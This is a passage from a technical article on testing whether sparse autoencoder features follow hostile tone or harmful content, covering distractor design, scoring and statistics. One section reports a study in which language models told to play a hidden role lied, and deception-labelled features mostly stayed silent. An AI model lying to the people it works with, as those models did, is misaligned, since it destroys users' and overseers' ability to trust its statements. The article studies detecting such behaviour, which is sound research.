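| Follows tone | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.865 | 0.065 | −0.03 |
| Follows harm | 0.95 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.02 | 0.065 | 0.865 | −0.03 |
| Needs both | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.465 | 0.465 | 0.87 |
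| Needs either | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.02 | 0.465 | 0.465 | −0.83 |

The last two features have the same tone effect and the same harm effect, and differ only in the interaction. Reports of such measurements should give all four rates.

Each rate is also an average over topics. A rate of 0.90 on harsh-harmless texts could mean that the feature fires on 90% of the texts on every topic, or that it fires on every scathing review and never on insults between friends. The second pattern would suggest a narrower explanation than "hostile wording". Splitting the neutral-harmful texts by topic can give a first hint about whether intent matters. If the rate of 0.10 is the average of 0.18 on plans to hurt someone and 0.02 on safety warnings, a harmful aim may make the feature slightly more likely to fire even when the wording is calm.

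A balanced set is necessary because tone can vary with topic in ordinary text. Jiang and colleagues looked for SAE features that occur together in 5,000 internet comments and found that features for offensive language co-occurred with features for race, gender and religion. A researcher who compared harsh comments with mild ones would therefore partly be comparing topics.

### What counts as firing

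The measured firing rates depend on the activation threshold, on how the researcher combines activations across tokens, and on the length of the texts.

A feature usually counts as firing when its activation is above zero. This is stricter than it sounds in many recent SAEs, because their activation function, JumpReLU, outputs zero unless a value passes a threshold learned for that feature. Karne checked one layer of Gemma 3 27B and found that the median active feature was at 1.67 times its threshold. Only 11.6% of active features were within 10% of their thresholds.

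A higher threshold measures how often the feature fires strongly, which can change the result. Suppose the researcher counts only values above half the feature's maximum on a separate set of threats, and the rates become 0.80 for harsh-harmful texts, 0.30 for harsh-harmless, 0.02 for neutral-harmful and 0 for neutral-harmless. The effect of tone falls from 0.865 to 0.54, the effect of harm rises to 0.26, and the interaction becomes 0.48. The feature fires on almost any harsh text, but it fires strongly mainly on harsh texts that are also harmful. Either threshold is valid, but the researcher should choose one for the main result before the run and report the result from the other beside it.

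There are several ways to combine a feature's values on the tokens of a text into one value. Ma and colleagues take the maximum, so a single strong token is enough to give the text a high value. Jiang and colleagues also take the maximum, but when they compare how often a feature occurs in two collections, they count a document only if more than one of its tokens activates the feature. Karne compared the alternatives and uses only the last token. With the maximum, the overlap between the feature sets of two texts was close to 1, which hid the differences of interest, and with the mean, the overlap varied erratically from layer to layer.

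That comparison covered thousands of features at once. For a single feature that might respond to an insult, the last token is a poor choice, because the insult may come early and the feature may be inactive again by the final full stop. The mean falls as the text gets longer, even if the insult is the same. If the feature has a value of 8 on each of the two words "pathetic worm" and zero elsewhere, the mean is 1 in a 16-token text and 0.25 in a 64-token text. The maximum is 8 in both, so it is the most natural choice here.

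The maximum tends to be higher for longer texts because they give the feature more chances to fire. If the feature fires by accident on one token in 500, independently for each token, it will fire at least once in 6% of 32-token texts and 40% of 256-token texts. In a set of long reviews and short polite notes, tone would then appear to have a large effect even if the feature had nothing to do with it. The four kinds of text should therefore have similar lengths.

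Cutting every text short creates the opposite problem. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, trimmed each feature's activating examples to the activating token and ten tokens on either side, and found that many features no longer fired on their own examples. They kept only features that had at least 15 examples in two million tokens and still fired on at least 90% of the trimmed examples. Together, these two rules removed an average of 35% of the features in smaller SAEs and 79% in one with about a million features. A researcher can run the same check by trimming a feature's activating examples to the length of the distractors. If the feature stops firing on many of them, its failure to fire on distractors of that length is weak evidence that it doesn't respond to that kind of text.

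### Reasoning features that respond to a few words

In the closest published experiment, Ma and colleagues asked whether features that fire more on step-by-step reasoning respond to the reasoning or to the phrases that usually accompany it. This is similar to asking whether a feature responds to harm or to hostile wording.

The team used 22 configurations. Fourteen combine seven model layers (three in Gemma 3 12B, three in Gemma 3 4B and one in a version of Llama 8B that DeepSeek trained to reason) with two collections of reasoning text. Six cover three other models, and the last two repeat one configuration with different ways of choosing features. In each configuration, the team ran the model on 1,000 reasoning texts and 1,000 general web texts, all cut to 64 tokens, and took up to 100 features that differed most between the two groups. The main measure of difference was Cohen's $d$, which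 is the difference between the two groups' averages divided by their pooled standard deviation.

For each feature, the team then found the words and short phrases that made it fire most strongly and inserted some of them into ordinary web text. One method put three such tokens at the start of the text. Others scattered them through the text, substituted them for existing words, or added two- and three-word phrases. The team compared 500 altered texts with 500 unaltered ones and classified the feature by the method that raised its maximum value most. A rise of 0.8 standard deviations or more counted as large, 0.5 to 0.8 as medium, and 0.2 to 0.5 as small.

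| Configurations | Features with any such rise | Features with a large rise |
|---|---|---|
| 14 main configurations | 45–90% | 23–66% |
| Llama 3.1 8B (2) | 67–83% | 26–37% |
| Gemma 2 9B and 2B (4) | 43–56% | 1–8% |
| Other ways of choosing features (2) | 95–96% | 59–65% |

Ma and colleagues report a range of 45–90% for all 22 configurations, but it covers only the 14 main ones. Including the other eight widens it to 43–96%. These percentages include features with small rises, so a counted feature need not fire on most of the altered texts. Across the main configurations combined, 74% of the features showed some rise and 44% showed a large one. The two Gemma 2 models were much less sensitive to inserted words, which suggests the strength of the effect depends on the model or its SAE.

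Choosing the best of several insertion methods could exaggerate the effect, but probably not by much. With 500 texts in each group, a rise of 0.2 standard deviations is about three standard errors, so noise alone would rarely produce one that large.

Inserted words did not fully reproduce the effect of reasoning text. At layer 22 of Gemma 3 12B, which had the fewest sensitive features of the 14 main configurations, insertion raised the median value only from 26 to 69, compared with 144 on real reasoning. The average rose from 417 to 550, close to the 558 on real reasoning, but a few features with very large values dominate the average.

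In the main configurations, 364 features showed no meaningful rise. The team tested 248 of these, at most 20 per configuration, with counterexamples from Gemini 3 Pro. All 248 failed, and Gemini's stated confidence was high for 236 of those verdicts. Another 126 features from the other eight configurations also failed.

Some of the counterexamples are persuasive. One feature fires on first-person planning phrases such as "I need to" and "I should". It did not fire on a passage that divides 17 candies between two children and works out that one is left over, because the passage never uses the first person. Others are open to dispute. The same feature fired on a passage about someone deciding which board is the bottom piece of a bookshelf, which Gemini classified as text without reasoning, though a reader might well call it reasoning. One rewording of a passage about recent AI research opens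 with a plain statement about current trends and shows no steps. If the rewording removed the reasoning, a feature that doesn't fire on it is behaving correctly. Since Gemini both wrote the texts and judged the features, separate human ratings would have made the result stronger.

A similar test for tone inserts an insult into a harmless recipe, as in "Simmer the lentils for twenty minutes, you pathetic worm." If the feature fires, a few hostile words are enough to activate it, even without harmful content. The feature might still respond only to phrases like "pathetic worm" rather than to tone in general. A scathing review without stock insults would test that.

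Ma and colleagues acknowledge that their tests do not rule out a feature that responds partly to phrases and partly to reasoning. The tests also do not rule out that the model represents reasoning across many features, none of which tracks it alone. Harm could also be represented across many features, so finding that one feature follows tone would not show that the model has no internal representation of harm.

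### Why an SAE might keep a cue and lose the content

The mathematical account that accompanies these experiments divides a text's activations into a stable cue of size $a$ and varied content of size $b$ spread over many directions. For example, if $a = b = 1$ and the sparsity penalty is $\lambda = 0.2$, the penalty reduces the cue from 1 to 0.9, so the cue keeps 81% of its energy (its squared size). On average, the SAE recovers at most 48% of the varied content's energy when that content is spread over 100 directions, and at most 0.3% when it is spread over 900.

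Ma and colleagues prove a similar limit for SAEs that keep only the $K$ largest values. If the content is spread over $m$ directions, the expected share of its energy that survives is at most

$$\frac{K}{m}\big(2\ln(2m)+2\big).$$

With $K = 10$ and $m = 1{,}000$, this is 17%.

The theorems and experiments concern reasoning, so treating hostile wording as the stable cue and harm as the varied content is an inference. Hostile wording is less uniform than a recurring word such as "wait", since "pathetic worm" and "witless, bloated insult of a film" share no words. Harm is probably less evenly spread than the theorem assumes, because one poisoning resembles another. An SAE might therefore learn separate features for poisoning, fraud and assault, each firing on calm texts about its own subject. We can tell which of these the SAE has learned only from the firing rates.

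### Features that survive a change of wording

Other evidence suggests that not every feature follows surface form. Karne ran Gemma 3 27B on several versions of each of 300 sentences and compared which features fired. The overlap between two versions is the number of features that fire on both divided by the number that fire on at least one.

| What differs between the two versions | Average overlap |
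|---|---|
| Alphabet (Serbian in Latin and Cyrillic letters) | 0.73 |
| Wording (English and reworded English) | 0.63 |
| Language (Serbian and Russian) | 0.50 |
| Alphabet, language and wording (English and reworded Russian) | 0.39 |
| Everything, including meaning (English and an unrelated Russian sentence) | 0.13 |

An English sentence and a reworded Russian version share almost no surface form, but the features they activated overlapped three times as much as those for unrelated sentences. The overlap reached 0.57 in the lower-middle layers. Many of these features must therefore be responding to something in the meaning.

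Individual features showed the same pattern. At layer 53, the deepest of the four layers tested, the content-labelled features that Karne had selected for firing in both English and Russian failed to fire on only 7.3% of reworded English sentences but on 94.5% of unrelated ones. A feature that depended on particular English words would not behave this way. The selection guarantees a favourable sample, so the result shows that such features exist but not how common they are. The sentences came from news, educational and travel writing, and rewording them changed their vocabulary but not how hostile they were, so a feature could pass this test and still depend on tone.

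The same features were far less reliable in Serbian. At layer 53 they missed 25.6% of the sentences in Latin letters and 34.6% in Cyrillic, although a program had converted one version into the other letter by letter. At layer 16 the rates were almost equal, at 20.8% and 21.3%. Karne suggests that features respond best to the forms of a meaning that appeared most often in the training data, and Serbian Cyrillic is rare on the web.

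A feature can thus follow content and still fire more often on some forms of it than on others. If threats in the training data were usually hostile, a real harm feature might have rates of 0.95 on harsh-harmful texts, 0.60 on neutral-harmful, 0.03 on harsh-harmless and 0.02 on neutral-harmless. The effect of harm is then 0.75 and the effect of tone 0.18. Harsh wording makes this feature fire more often on harmful texts but has almost no effect on harmless ones such as scathing reviews, where the rate is 0.03. A researcher who looked only at the drop from 0.95 to 0.60 could mistake the feature for a tone feature.

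Some misses are instead due to a poor label. Karne read 60 of the Serbian sentences that features had missed and judged that only 58% contained the labelled concept, even partly. In the rest, the feature had fired on the English and Russian versions for a reason the label did not mention. Human ratings of harm guard against the same problem in the neutral-harmful texts.

### Features for informal wording

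SAEs also contain features that seem to respond to how something is said. *A Universal Vibe?* (Kialy, Shtarkberg and Klein, 2026) studied slang in Gemma 2 9B using words that have both a slang and a literal sense, such as "fire", which can describe a great film or a burning city. The researchers collected sentences with 130 such words in English, 18 in Hebrew and 15 in Russian, and GPT-4o-mini labelled each use as slang or literal. They recorded each feature's values only at the tokens of the ambiguous word, so the word itself could not explain a difference between slang and literal uses.

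They ranked all 131,072 features in each of two layers by a difference in firing rates,

$$\Delta_i = \Pr[f_i>0 \mid \text{slang}] - \Pr[f_i>0 \mid \text{literal}],$$

where $f_i$ is the value of feature $i$. This is the same kind of quantity as the effect of tone, but measured without separate groups for content. Nine features at layer 9 and ten at layer 20 were among the top 100 in all three languages. When the researchers shuffled the slang and literal labels 10,000 times, the overlap averaged 0.74 features and never exceeded seven.

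No single feature captured slang well. One at layer 20 had a precision of 0.966 and a recall of 0.240, which means it fired on 24% of the slang and, given the numbers of slang and literal tokens, about 0.6% of the literal uses. Another fired on more than 85% of the slang but also on many literal uses. An explanation such as "informal language" would fit both features, but their firing rates would distinguish them.

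Two sentences that share a word can still differ in meaning. One that calls a film "fire" differs from one about a burning city in subject and feeling as well as formality. Kialy and colleagues acknowledge this and doubt that formality can ever be separated cleanly from meaning. They describe the features as strongly associated with informal wording, not as a pure representation of it. Slang is also often friendly, so the study provides little evidence about hostility in particular. It does make it plausible that an SAE could have a feature for hostile manner that fires across many subjects.

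The same limit applies to tone and harm. A threat becomes slightly less threatening when a writer removes all contempt from it, and a savage review can hurt the director's feelings. If the effect of tone is still large among texts that human raters judged equally harmful, any remaining difference in harm is unlikely to explain it.

### What a silent feature shows

Intent is harder to measure because an honest statement and a lie can use the same words. In *The Secret Agenda*, DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues (2025) adapted a party game in which players hide their allegiance. They told a language model that it was the secret Fascist Leader, that its only concern was to win, and that the other players were demanding to know which side it was on. All 38 models they tested lied at least once.

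For Gemma 2, the team also checked SAE features whose machine-written labels mention deception. The features labelled "deception and betrayal", "deception and manipulation", "falsehoods in political speech" and "misinformation in news contexts" did not fire during most of the lies in this game. Only one, labelled as secrecy in interactions, fired reliably.

The features' failure to fire when Gemma lied is evidence against reading "deception" as an intent label, meaning that the feature fires when the model itself sets out to deceive. The labels could still be accurate about text. Gemma's lie begins "Let me be unequivocally clear: I am a Liberal", which doesn't mention deceit, so a feature that fires on stories about betrayal could have an accurate content label and still not fire here.

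It also doesn't show that the model has no internal representation of lying. DeLeeuw and colleagues suggest that the labels may be inaccurate, or that deception may arise from computations spread across many features. A feature for lying might also have an unhelpful label or no label. Jiang and colleagues found descriptions for only 61,521 of the 65,536 features in a public SAE for Llama 3.3 70B, and suggest that this may be because its developer, Goodfire, had removed many harmful ones.

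The same caution applies to the one feature that fired. The game is about secret roles, so a secrecy feature might fire just as often when a player tells the truth. A fairer test would keep the reply "I am a Liberal" and change only the role in the prompt, so that the same words are a lie in the first version and true in the second. A feature for lying should fire only in the first version.

The same study reports a more positive result for insider trading. The team gave a Llama 70B model 149 prompts and compared its SAE activations when it made the illegal trade with those when it refused. The two groups formed visibly separate clusters without the use of labels. But in a smaller 8B model, the features that differed most had labels such as "Quantity fields in structured data" and "Trade execution code patterns". These labels suggest that the groups differed in subject and format more than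 in honesty, perhaps because the prompts were worded differently.

The samples were small, at 2 to 30 games per model, and the team calls the findings preliminary. If a feature doesn't fire on any of ten lies, its true firing rate could still be as high as 26% at the usual 95% confidence level. If it doesn't fire on any of 100 texts, the upper limit is 3%.

Even a feature with a good explanation can fail to fire on texts that fit the explanation. Tian and colleagues gave GPT-4.1-mini a feature's activating examples, without any explanation, asked for ten similar texts, and measured how often the feature fired on them. Of 1,347 features whose explanations scored at least 0.9 in an automated test, 82 fired on at most half of the new texts, and 23 on at most a fifth. Poor imitation does not explain these failures. People judged 79% of a sample of the texts that failed to activate the feature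 "indistinguishable" from its real examples, and gave the same rating to 83% of real examples.

A researcher therefore can't interpret a low rate on scathing reviews without knowing the rate on new threats. If a feature fires on 50% of new threats, 47% of scathing reviews, 3% of polite frauds and 2% of recipes, its tone effect is only 0.46. But it fires on reviews almost as often as on threats, so the tone label correctly identifies what the feature responds to and is wrong only in implying that the feature fires every time that tone appears.

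One known cause of such gaps is feature absorption, in which a general feature does not fire because a more specific one fires instead. Tian and colleagues give the example of a mathematics feature that does not fire on algebra when the SAE has a separate algebra feature. Similarly, a feature for hostile wording might not fire on film reviews because the SAE has another feature for scathing reviews. Listing the other features that fire on those texts can reveal the more specific one.

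## Scoring the rival explanations on the distractors

To compare rival explanations on the distractors, a researcher runs detection, fuzzing or simulation on the same fixed texts once with each explanation, then compares the answers text by text. Detection works without changes. Fuzzing needs a new rule for marking texts where the feature doesn't fire, and simulation needs care because its formula fails on those texts.

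### Detection on 80 distractors

The scorer should see the same texts in the same batches of five for every explanation, because it may judge a text partly by the others in its batch. Each batch should also mix the kinds of text, since a grumpy email could look hostile next to four recipes but mild next to four savage reviews.

Suppose a test has 40 harsh-harmless and 40 neutral-harmful texts, and the feature fires on 36 of the harsh-harmless texts and 4 of the neutral-harmful ones. Suppose also that the scorer applies every label perfectly, which real scorers do not. The tone label predicts that the feature fires on all the harsh-harmless texts and none of the others, so it is correct for 36 + 36 = 72 of the 80 texts. The content label predicts the reverse, so it is correct for 4 + 4 = 8.

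The two accuracies, 0.90 and 0.10, have to sum to one because the labels make opposite predictions about whether the feature fires on each distractor, so exactly one label is right each time. The content label's low score therefore restates the same 80 results and adds no further evidence. That score also covers only the distractors, and the label might do very well on ordinary text. If a real scorer's two accuracies don't sum to one, the scorer must have misapplied at least one of the labels.

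### "Harsh and harmful" and "harsh or harmful"

Two combined labels are also worth testing. "Harsh and harmful" implies that the feature activates on none of the 80 distractors, since each has only one of the two properties, while "harsh or harmful" implies that it activates on all of them.

| Label | Right about harsh-harmless texts | Right about neutral-harmful texts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
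| Tone | 36 of 40 | 36 of 40 | 72 of 80 |
| Content | 4 of 40 | 4 of 40 | 8 of 80 |
| Harsh and harmful | 4 of 40 | 36 of 40 | 40 of 80 |
| Harsh or harmful | 36 of 40 | 4 of 40 | 40 of 80 |

Both combined labels get 40 of 80, although they disagree about every text. The totals for the tone and content labels can be just as uninformative, since each would get 40 of 80 whether the feature fired on all the distractors, none of them, or half of each kind. Researchers should report the results separately for each kind of text.

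Balanced accuracy doesn't solve this problem, because a label that gives the same prediction for every text always scores 0.5. If the feature fired on only 2 of the 80 distractors, "harsh and harmful" would give the correct prediction for 78 of them and still score 0.5.

*From Input to Output* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) measures how often a feature fires on texts that should activate it and how often it stays silent on similar texts that should not. It combines the two shares using their harmonic mean, $2AB/(A+B)$, which penalises a large gap between them. The harmonic mean of the results on the two kinds of distractor is 0.90 for the tone label, 0.10 for the content label and 0.18 for each combined label. The combined labels fall from 0.50 but remain tied, so the harmonic mean can't replace the separate results.

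### Which explanation a pattern supports

The next table includes the harsh-harmful and neutral-harmless texts as well as the distractors. "High" means close to the rate at which the feature fires on new texts that resemble its known activating examples.

| Harsh, harmful | Harsh, harmless | Neutral, harmful | Neutral, harmless | Explanation supported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | Low | Low | Tone |
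| High | Low | High | Low | Content or intent |
| High | Low | Low | Low | Harsh and harmful |
| High | High | High | Low | Harsh or harmful |
| High | High | High | High | Neither; the feature follows something all the texts share |
| Low | Low | Low | Low | Neither; the new texts lack whatever activates the feature |
| High | High on some topics | High on some topics | Low | Several meanings, or a narrower rule |

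The second pattern fits the content and intent labels equally well unless some of the neutral-harmful texts have no harmful aim, as with poison warnings. The last pattern shows up only when the researcher splits the results by topic. If a feature fires on scathing reviews and calm accounts of poisonings, but not on insults between friends or polite fraud, two separate descriptions would fit it better than a general rule of "harsh or harmful".

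Marin-Llobet and Ferrando (2026), in *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents*, built a system that looks for features with several meanings. It scores several explanations of one feature and flags the feature if explanations with clearly different content do about equally well. For one Gemma 2 feature, "Coding snippets and equations" and "Terms related to medical research and methodologies" had average ranks of 2.29 and 2.57 across seven measures, where 1 is best. But a tone label and a content label would also do equally well on a test made of threats and recipes, so the system could wrongly conclude that the feature has two meanings. Before accepting a flag, a researcher should check that the test included texts on which the explanations make different predictions.

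### Mixing distractors with ordinary texts

Adding the distractors to an existing test set and reporting a single score hides most of the difference between the labels. If the other texts are half threats, on which the feature always fires, and half recipes, on which it never does, then both labels are correct for all of them.

| Test set | Tone label | Content label | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 distractors | 0.900 | 0.100 | 0.800 |
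| 80 distractors and 200 ordinary texts | 0.971 | 0.743 | 0.229 |
| 80 distractors and 920 ordinary texts | 0.992 | 0.928 | 0.064 |
| 80 distractors and 7,920 ordinary texts | 0.999 | 0.991 | 0.008 |

The second row adds as many ordinary texts as Paulo and colleagues use in their standard test. By the third row the content label scores 0.93, which most researchers would consider excellent, but it is still wrong about 72 of the 80 distractors. The gap shrinks in proportion to the share of disputed texts, as the limit for random test texts predicts. Scores on ordinary texts can still show that an explanation is broadly relevant, but they belong in a separate column.

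### Marking tokens for fuzzing

If the feature fires on a distractor, the researcher marks the tokens it fires on for fuzzing, as usual. If the feature doesn't fire, the researcher has to choose other tokens to mark.

Random marks, which Neuronpedia describes adding in the same proportion as in the activating texts, work badly for distractors. Take the review "A witless, bloated insult of a film. The director should be ashamed of every frame", and suppose that the feature is silent on it. Four of its 15 words are hostile ("witless", "bloated", "insult" and "ashamed"). If a program marks two words at random, the chance that both are hostile is

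$$\frac{4}{15}\times\frac{3}{14}\approx 0.06.$$

A strict scorer given the tone label would therefore reject the marks about 94% of the time, and the label would gain a point each time. But a scathing review that doesn't activate the feature is evidence against the tone label.

A better rule is to mark the tokens on which a rival label implies that the feature should fire. In a silent harsh-harmless text, these are the most hostile words. The scorer should accept them under the tone label, which is the wrong answer, and correctly reject them under the content label. In a silent neutral-harmful text, the marked words state the harm, such as "her savings should be ours", so the tone label gains the point that the content label loses. A silent text that is both harsh and harmful needs two versions, one with the hostile words marked and one with the harmful words marked.

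People should choose which words to mark in every distractor before anyone runs the model, because nobody knows yet which texts the feature won't fire on. Each distractor should have as many marked tokens as the feature usually fires on. The scorer must reject a text if any marked token doesn't fit the label, so extra marks in texts where the feature doesn't fire would make rejection more likely under every label.

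If the feature fires on the hostile words in 36 reviews and on the harmful words in four frauds, fuzzing with those words marked gives the same totals as detection, 72 and 8. If it fires on the commas in the reviews instead, the tone label still scores 72 in detection but gets all 36 reviews wrong in fuzzing.

### Pooling the texts for simulation

The simulation score is a correlation between predicted and true values. If either set of values is constant, its deviations from the average are all zero and the formula divides by zero. This happens on a single text where the feature never fires, because every true value is zero. It also happens when the simulator predicts zero for every token, as it should for a film review under the content label.

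Averaging one correlation per text therefore leaves out much of the evidence. *SAGE* (Han, Xu and colleagues, 2025) computes its main predictive score this way, over texts on which the feature fires strongly, moderately or weakly. On the 80 distractors, the same method would produce a tie.

To see why, suppose that each text has 32 tokens, and that the feature has a value of 8 on two tokens of each text on which it fires and zero on all other tokens. When a label implies that the feature fires on a text, the simulator predicts 10 for two tokens. If the feature does fire, these are the correct two tokens. With the tone label, the correlation is defined only for the 36 reviews on which the feature fires, and with the content label, only for the four frauds on which it fires. The correlation is 1 for each of these texts.

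| Method | Tone label | Content label |
|---|---|---|
| Average over texts with a defined correlation | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Average over all texts, with undefined correlations set to zero | 0.45 | 0.05 |
| One correlation over the tokens of all 80 texts | 0.90 | 0.07 |

Setting undefined correlations to zero separates the labels, but it gives the tone label nothing for the 36 frauds on which it correctly implies silence. Pooling all the tokens into one calculation avoids both problems. There are 2,560 tokens. The feature fires on 80 of them, and with the tone label the simulator also picks 80, of which 72 are correct. Since each list contains only zeros and one other value, the correlation simplifies to

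$$r=\frac{72\times 2560-80\times 80}{80\times(2560-80)}\approx 0.90.$$

With the content label, 8 of the 80 are correct, and the same formula gives a score of 0.07. These scores are correlations rather than fractions of correct answers, so they don't have to sum to one.

To report scores by kind of text, a researcher needs to pool each kind of distractor with the same set of threats and recipes, so that the simulator's predictions vary under every label. On the harsh-harmless texts alone, the simulator predicts zero throughout under the content label, and the correlation is again undefined.

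### Testing whether the difference could be chance

When two labels lead the scorer to the same verdict on a text, they are both right or both wrong, so the text can't show which label is better. A paired test therefore uses only the texts on which the verdicts differ. If the labels were equally good, each would be right about half of these texts, as in a series of coin tosses. When the less successful label is right about $b$ of $n$ disputed texts, the probability of a split at least this uneven in either direction is

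$$p = 2\sum_{i=0}^{b}\binom{n}{i}\frac{1}{2^{n}}.$$

This is the exact form of McNemar's test. With ten disputed texts, a split of 8 to 2 gives a $p$ of about 0.11, which is weak evidence. A split of 9 to 1 gives about 0.02. A result below 0.05 requires at least six disputed texts, and with only six, all must favour the same label. The 72 to 8 split in the example gives a $p$ of about $5\times10^{-14}$. Adding thousands of ordinary texts on which the verdicts agree doesn't change these values.

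The number of disputed texts needed depends on how uneven the true split is. The table shows roughly how many give an 80% chance of $p < 0.05$.

| Share of disputed texts on which the better label is right | Disputed texts needed |
|---|---|
| 90% | 12 |
| 80% | 20 |
| 70% | 50 |
| 60% | 200 |

Forty texts of each kind are thus plenty for a feature that clearly follows tone or content, but too few for one with only a slight preference. A small $p$ shows only that one label is better than the other. If the tone label beats the content label 60 to 20, it is still wrong about a quarter of the texts.

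The test can also miss a clear pattern. If the feature fires on 36 of the 40 texts of each kind, the tone label wins 36 to 4 on the harsh-harmless texts and loses 36 to 4 on the neutral-harmful ones. The overall split is then 40 to 40 and $p$ is 1, although the feature plainly fits "harsh or harmful". Running the test separately on each kind of text reveals the pattern.

### Rewrites of the same text

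The coin-toss calculation assumes the texts are independent, but rewrites of one template are not. If a feature fires on "That gullible old fool Mrs Hale" because of the word "fool", it will probably also fire when a researcher changes only the name.

Suppose the tone label wins 9 to 1, but its nine wins come from three templates with three versions each, and its one loss comes from a fourth template. Counting each template once changes the result to 3 to 1 and raises $p$ from 0.02 to 0.63.

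A standard approximation shows how much information such a set contains. If each template has $m$ versions and the results within a template have a correlation of $\rho$, then $n$ texts are worth about

$$\frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. With four versions per template and a correlation of 0.8, 80 texts are worth about 24.

Counting each template once is simple, but it treats a 4-to-0 win for a label the same as a 3-to-1 win. A permutation test uses the margin. The researcher subtracts the content label's wins from the tone label's for each template, then adds up the differences. A program recalculates the sum thousands of times, each time reversing the sign of the differences for a random selection of templates. The value of $p$ is the share of these sums that are at least as far from zero as the original. All the rewrites of a text count as one template, even if some are harsh-harmless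 and others neutral-harmful.

### Testing many features

If a researcher tests 1,000 features whose two labels are equally good, up to 50 will have a $p$ below 0.05 by chance. The strictest common remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the threshold by the number of tests. Each feature then needs a $p$ below 0.00005, which takes at least 16 disputed texts that all favour the same label.

The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is less strict. It limits the expected share of false results among those a researcher reports. The researcher sorts the $m$ values of $p$ from smallest to largest and finds the last one that satisfies

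$$p_{(k)} \le \frac{k}{m}\,q,$$

where $k$ is its position in the list and $q$ is the share of false results that the researcher will accept. That result and all those before it count as findings. For example, five features might have values of 0.001, 0.012, 0.021, 0.045 and 0.30. With $q$ at 0.05, the limits are 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.04 and 0.05, so the first three features pass. Only the first would pass with the Bonferroni correction.

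Marin-Llobet and Ferrando use this procedure when their system searches thousands of features for those that fire more on one group of prompts than on others. They also require a minimum size of difference, because a tiny difference can be statistically reliable in a large sample. The procedure doesn't protect against a flaw that all the tests share. If one batch of reviews contains real threats, they will skew the comparison for every feature in the same way.

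### Agents that write and test several explanations

Writing rival explanations and test texts for thousands of features takes too long by hand, so several teams have built language-model agents to do it. *Multi-shot AutoInterp* proposes that some features may seem impossible to explain only because earlier methods gave the explainer one attempt. An agent can instead write an explanation, test it on new sentences and revise it.

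SAGE, by Han and colleagues, starts with a feature's ten strongest examples and writes four explanations. Its instructions require at least one statement about what should not activate the feature. For each explanation, the system writes a test text, runs the model and records the feature's value. It then accepts the explanation, rejects it, refines it, or keeps it and tries a different text. If several explanations survive, the final description combines them.

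These tests can reveal limits that a list of strong examples doesn't show. Neuronpedia explained one Qwen3 4B feature as responding to English contractions with "n't". SAGE tried "won't" and "don't", found that neither activated the feature, and narrowed the explanation to "can't". For a Gemma 2 feature about locks in computer code, SAGE tested a sentence about turning the lock on a door, which also didn't activate the feature. Like a scathing film review, this sentence keeps one property of the activating examples and removes the other.

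Han and colleagues compared SAGE with Neuronpedia's explanations on ten features in each of four layers of three models. GPT-5 wrote the explanations for both methods. One measure was the share of new texts, written from the explanation alone, that raised the feature to at least half of its highest value on the original examples. Over the 12 layers, this share averaged 0.59 for SAGE and 0.30 for Neuronpedia. The average correlation in simulation differed less, at 0.71 for SAGE and 0.64 for Neuronpedia. Like other tests that use generated texts, the first measure favours narrow explanations. The second averages one correlation per text, so texts that don't activate the feature can't lower the score of an explanation that is too broad.

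Other comparisons are less favourable to agents. In 2026, Parkhamchuk and Payne compared an agent with Delphi, EleutherAI's software for the one-attempt method that Paulo and colleagues developed. They first checked Delphi's explanations of 50 Gemma 2 features by hand and found problems with 19. They then gave their agent tools to address these problems, including one that writes pairs of texts differing only in the property being tested. Interpretability experts also wrote explanations, using Neuronpedia to try out prompts and change the feature's value. The table shows average scores on 27 features. The embedding score measures whether a program rates the activating texts as closer in meaning to the explanation than the other texts.

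| Explanations by | Detection | Fuzzing | Embedding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi | 85.1% | 78.8% | 87.5% |
| Agent | 80.9% | 76.5% | 87.5% |
| Human experts | 58.0% | 58.9% | 85.9% |

The agent did no better than Delphi overall, although Parkhamchuk and Payne found its explanations shorter and more readable. It also corrected some of Delphi's errors, such as attributing a feature to the preposition "on" rather than to television-related nouns. The experts' low scores are probably due more to the scorer's difficulty with detailed explanations than to inaccuracy. The agent cost between $0.39 and $1.70 per feature, so its extra tests added substantial expense without improving the score.

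Marin-Llobet and Ferrando report that revising an explanation usually helps. Their agent writes 12 texts that should activate the feature and 12 matched texts that should not, scores each explanation on seven measures, and revises it up to four times. A revised explanation ranked above the original for 79% of 300 features with Gemini 2.5 Pro as the agent, 83% of 60 features with Claude 4 Sonnet, and 64% of 1,600 features with GPT-4o mini.

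These figures are hard to interpret because one original competes with four revisions. If all five were equally good and their scores varied independently, a revision would score highest 80% of the time by chance. If the four revisions were almost identical, the figure would be closer to 50%. Comparing the original directly with the last revision on new texts would show how much the revisions help.

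In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) tested an agent on the related task of explaining what individual parts of a model contribute to a known computation. The agent made an average of 14 tool calls per part. Its explanations matched published human ones about as well as those from a single-attempt method given a fixed set of experimental results, with no consistent advantage for the agent.

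### Why the final test needs new texts

An agent that revises its explanation to raise a score will partly fit the explanation to the test. Parkhamchuk and Payne's agent once tried 45 rewordings in a row without running another experiment, and gained about 2%. A simple script beat both the agent and Delphi by trying several styles of explanation and keeping the highest-scoring one.

Chance alone can produce such gains. Suppose 45 wordings all have a true accuracy of 0.80, and an agent scores each on 100 texts. If their errors were independent, the best would score about 0.89 on average. Real rewordings share most of their errors, so the increase would be smaller, but chance could still easily produce a 2% gain.

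The problem is worse if the agent can also change the test. On the harmonic mean described above, DAFI, the agent by Liu, Li and colleagues, scored 91.4% on 100 features, compared with 78.3% for SAGE. But DAFI revises its explanations against that measure for up to ten rounds and keeps the best result. When too few of its positive texts activate the feature, it can narrow the explanation and write new positive texts. It also recalculates the firing threshold for each explanation. A higher score can therefore come from a better explanation, an easier set of texts or a different threshold.

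Agents are still useful for producing the rivals. A researcher could have an agent write and revise a tone label, a content label and the two combined labels using one set of topics, then freeze the wording of all four and score them once on distractors about other topics. Every label would get the same texts and the same threshold. If the tone label beats the content label by 30 to 10 on the revision texts but only by 21 to 19 on the new ones, its earlier lead depended on the texts the agent used to revise it.

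## Errors that come from the scorer and from how test items are built

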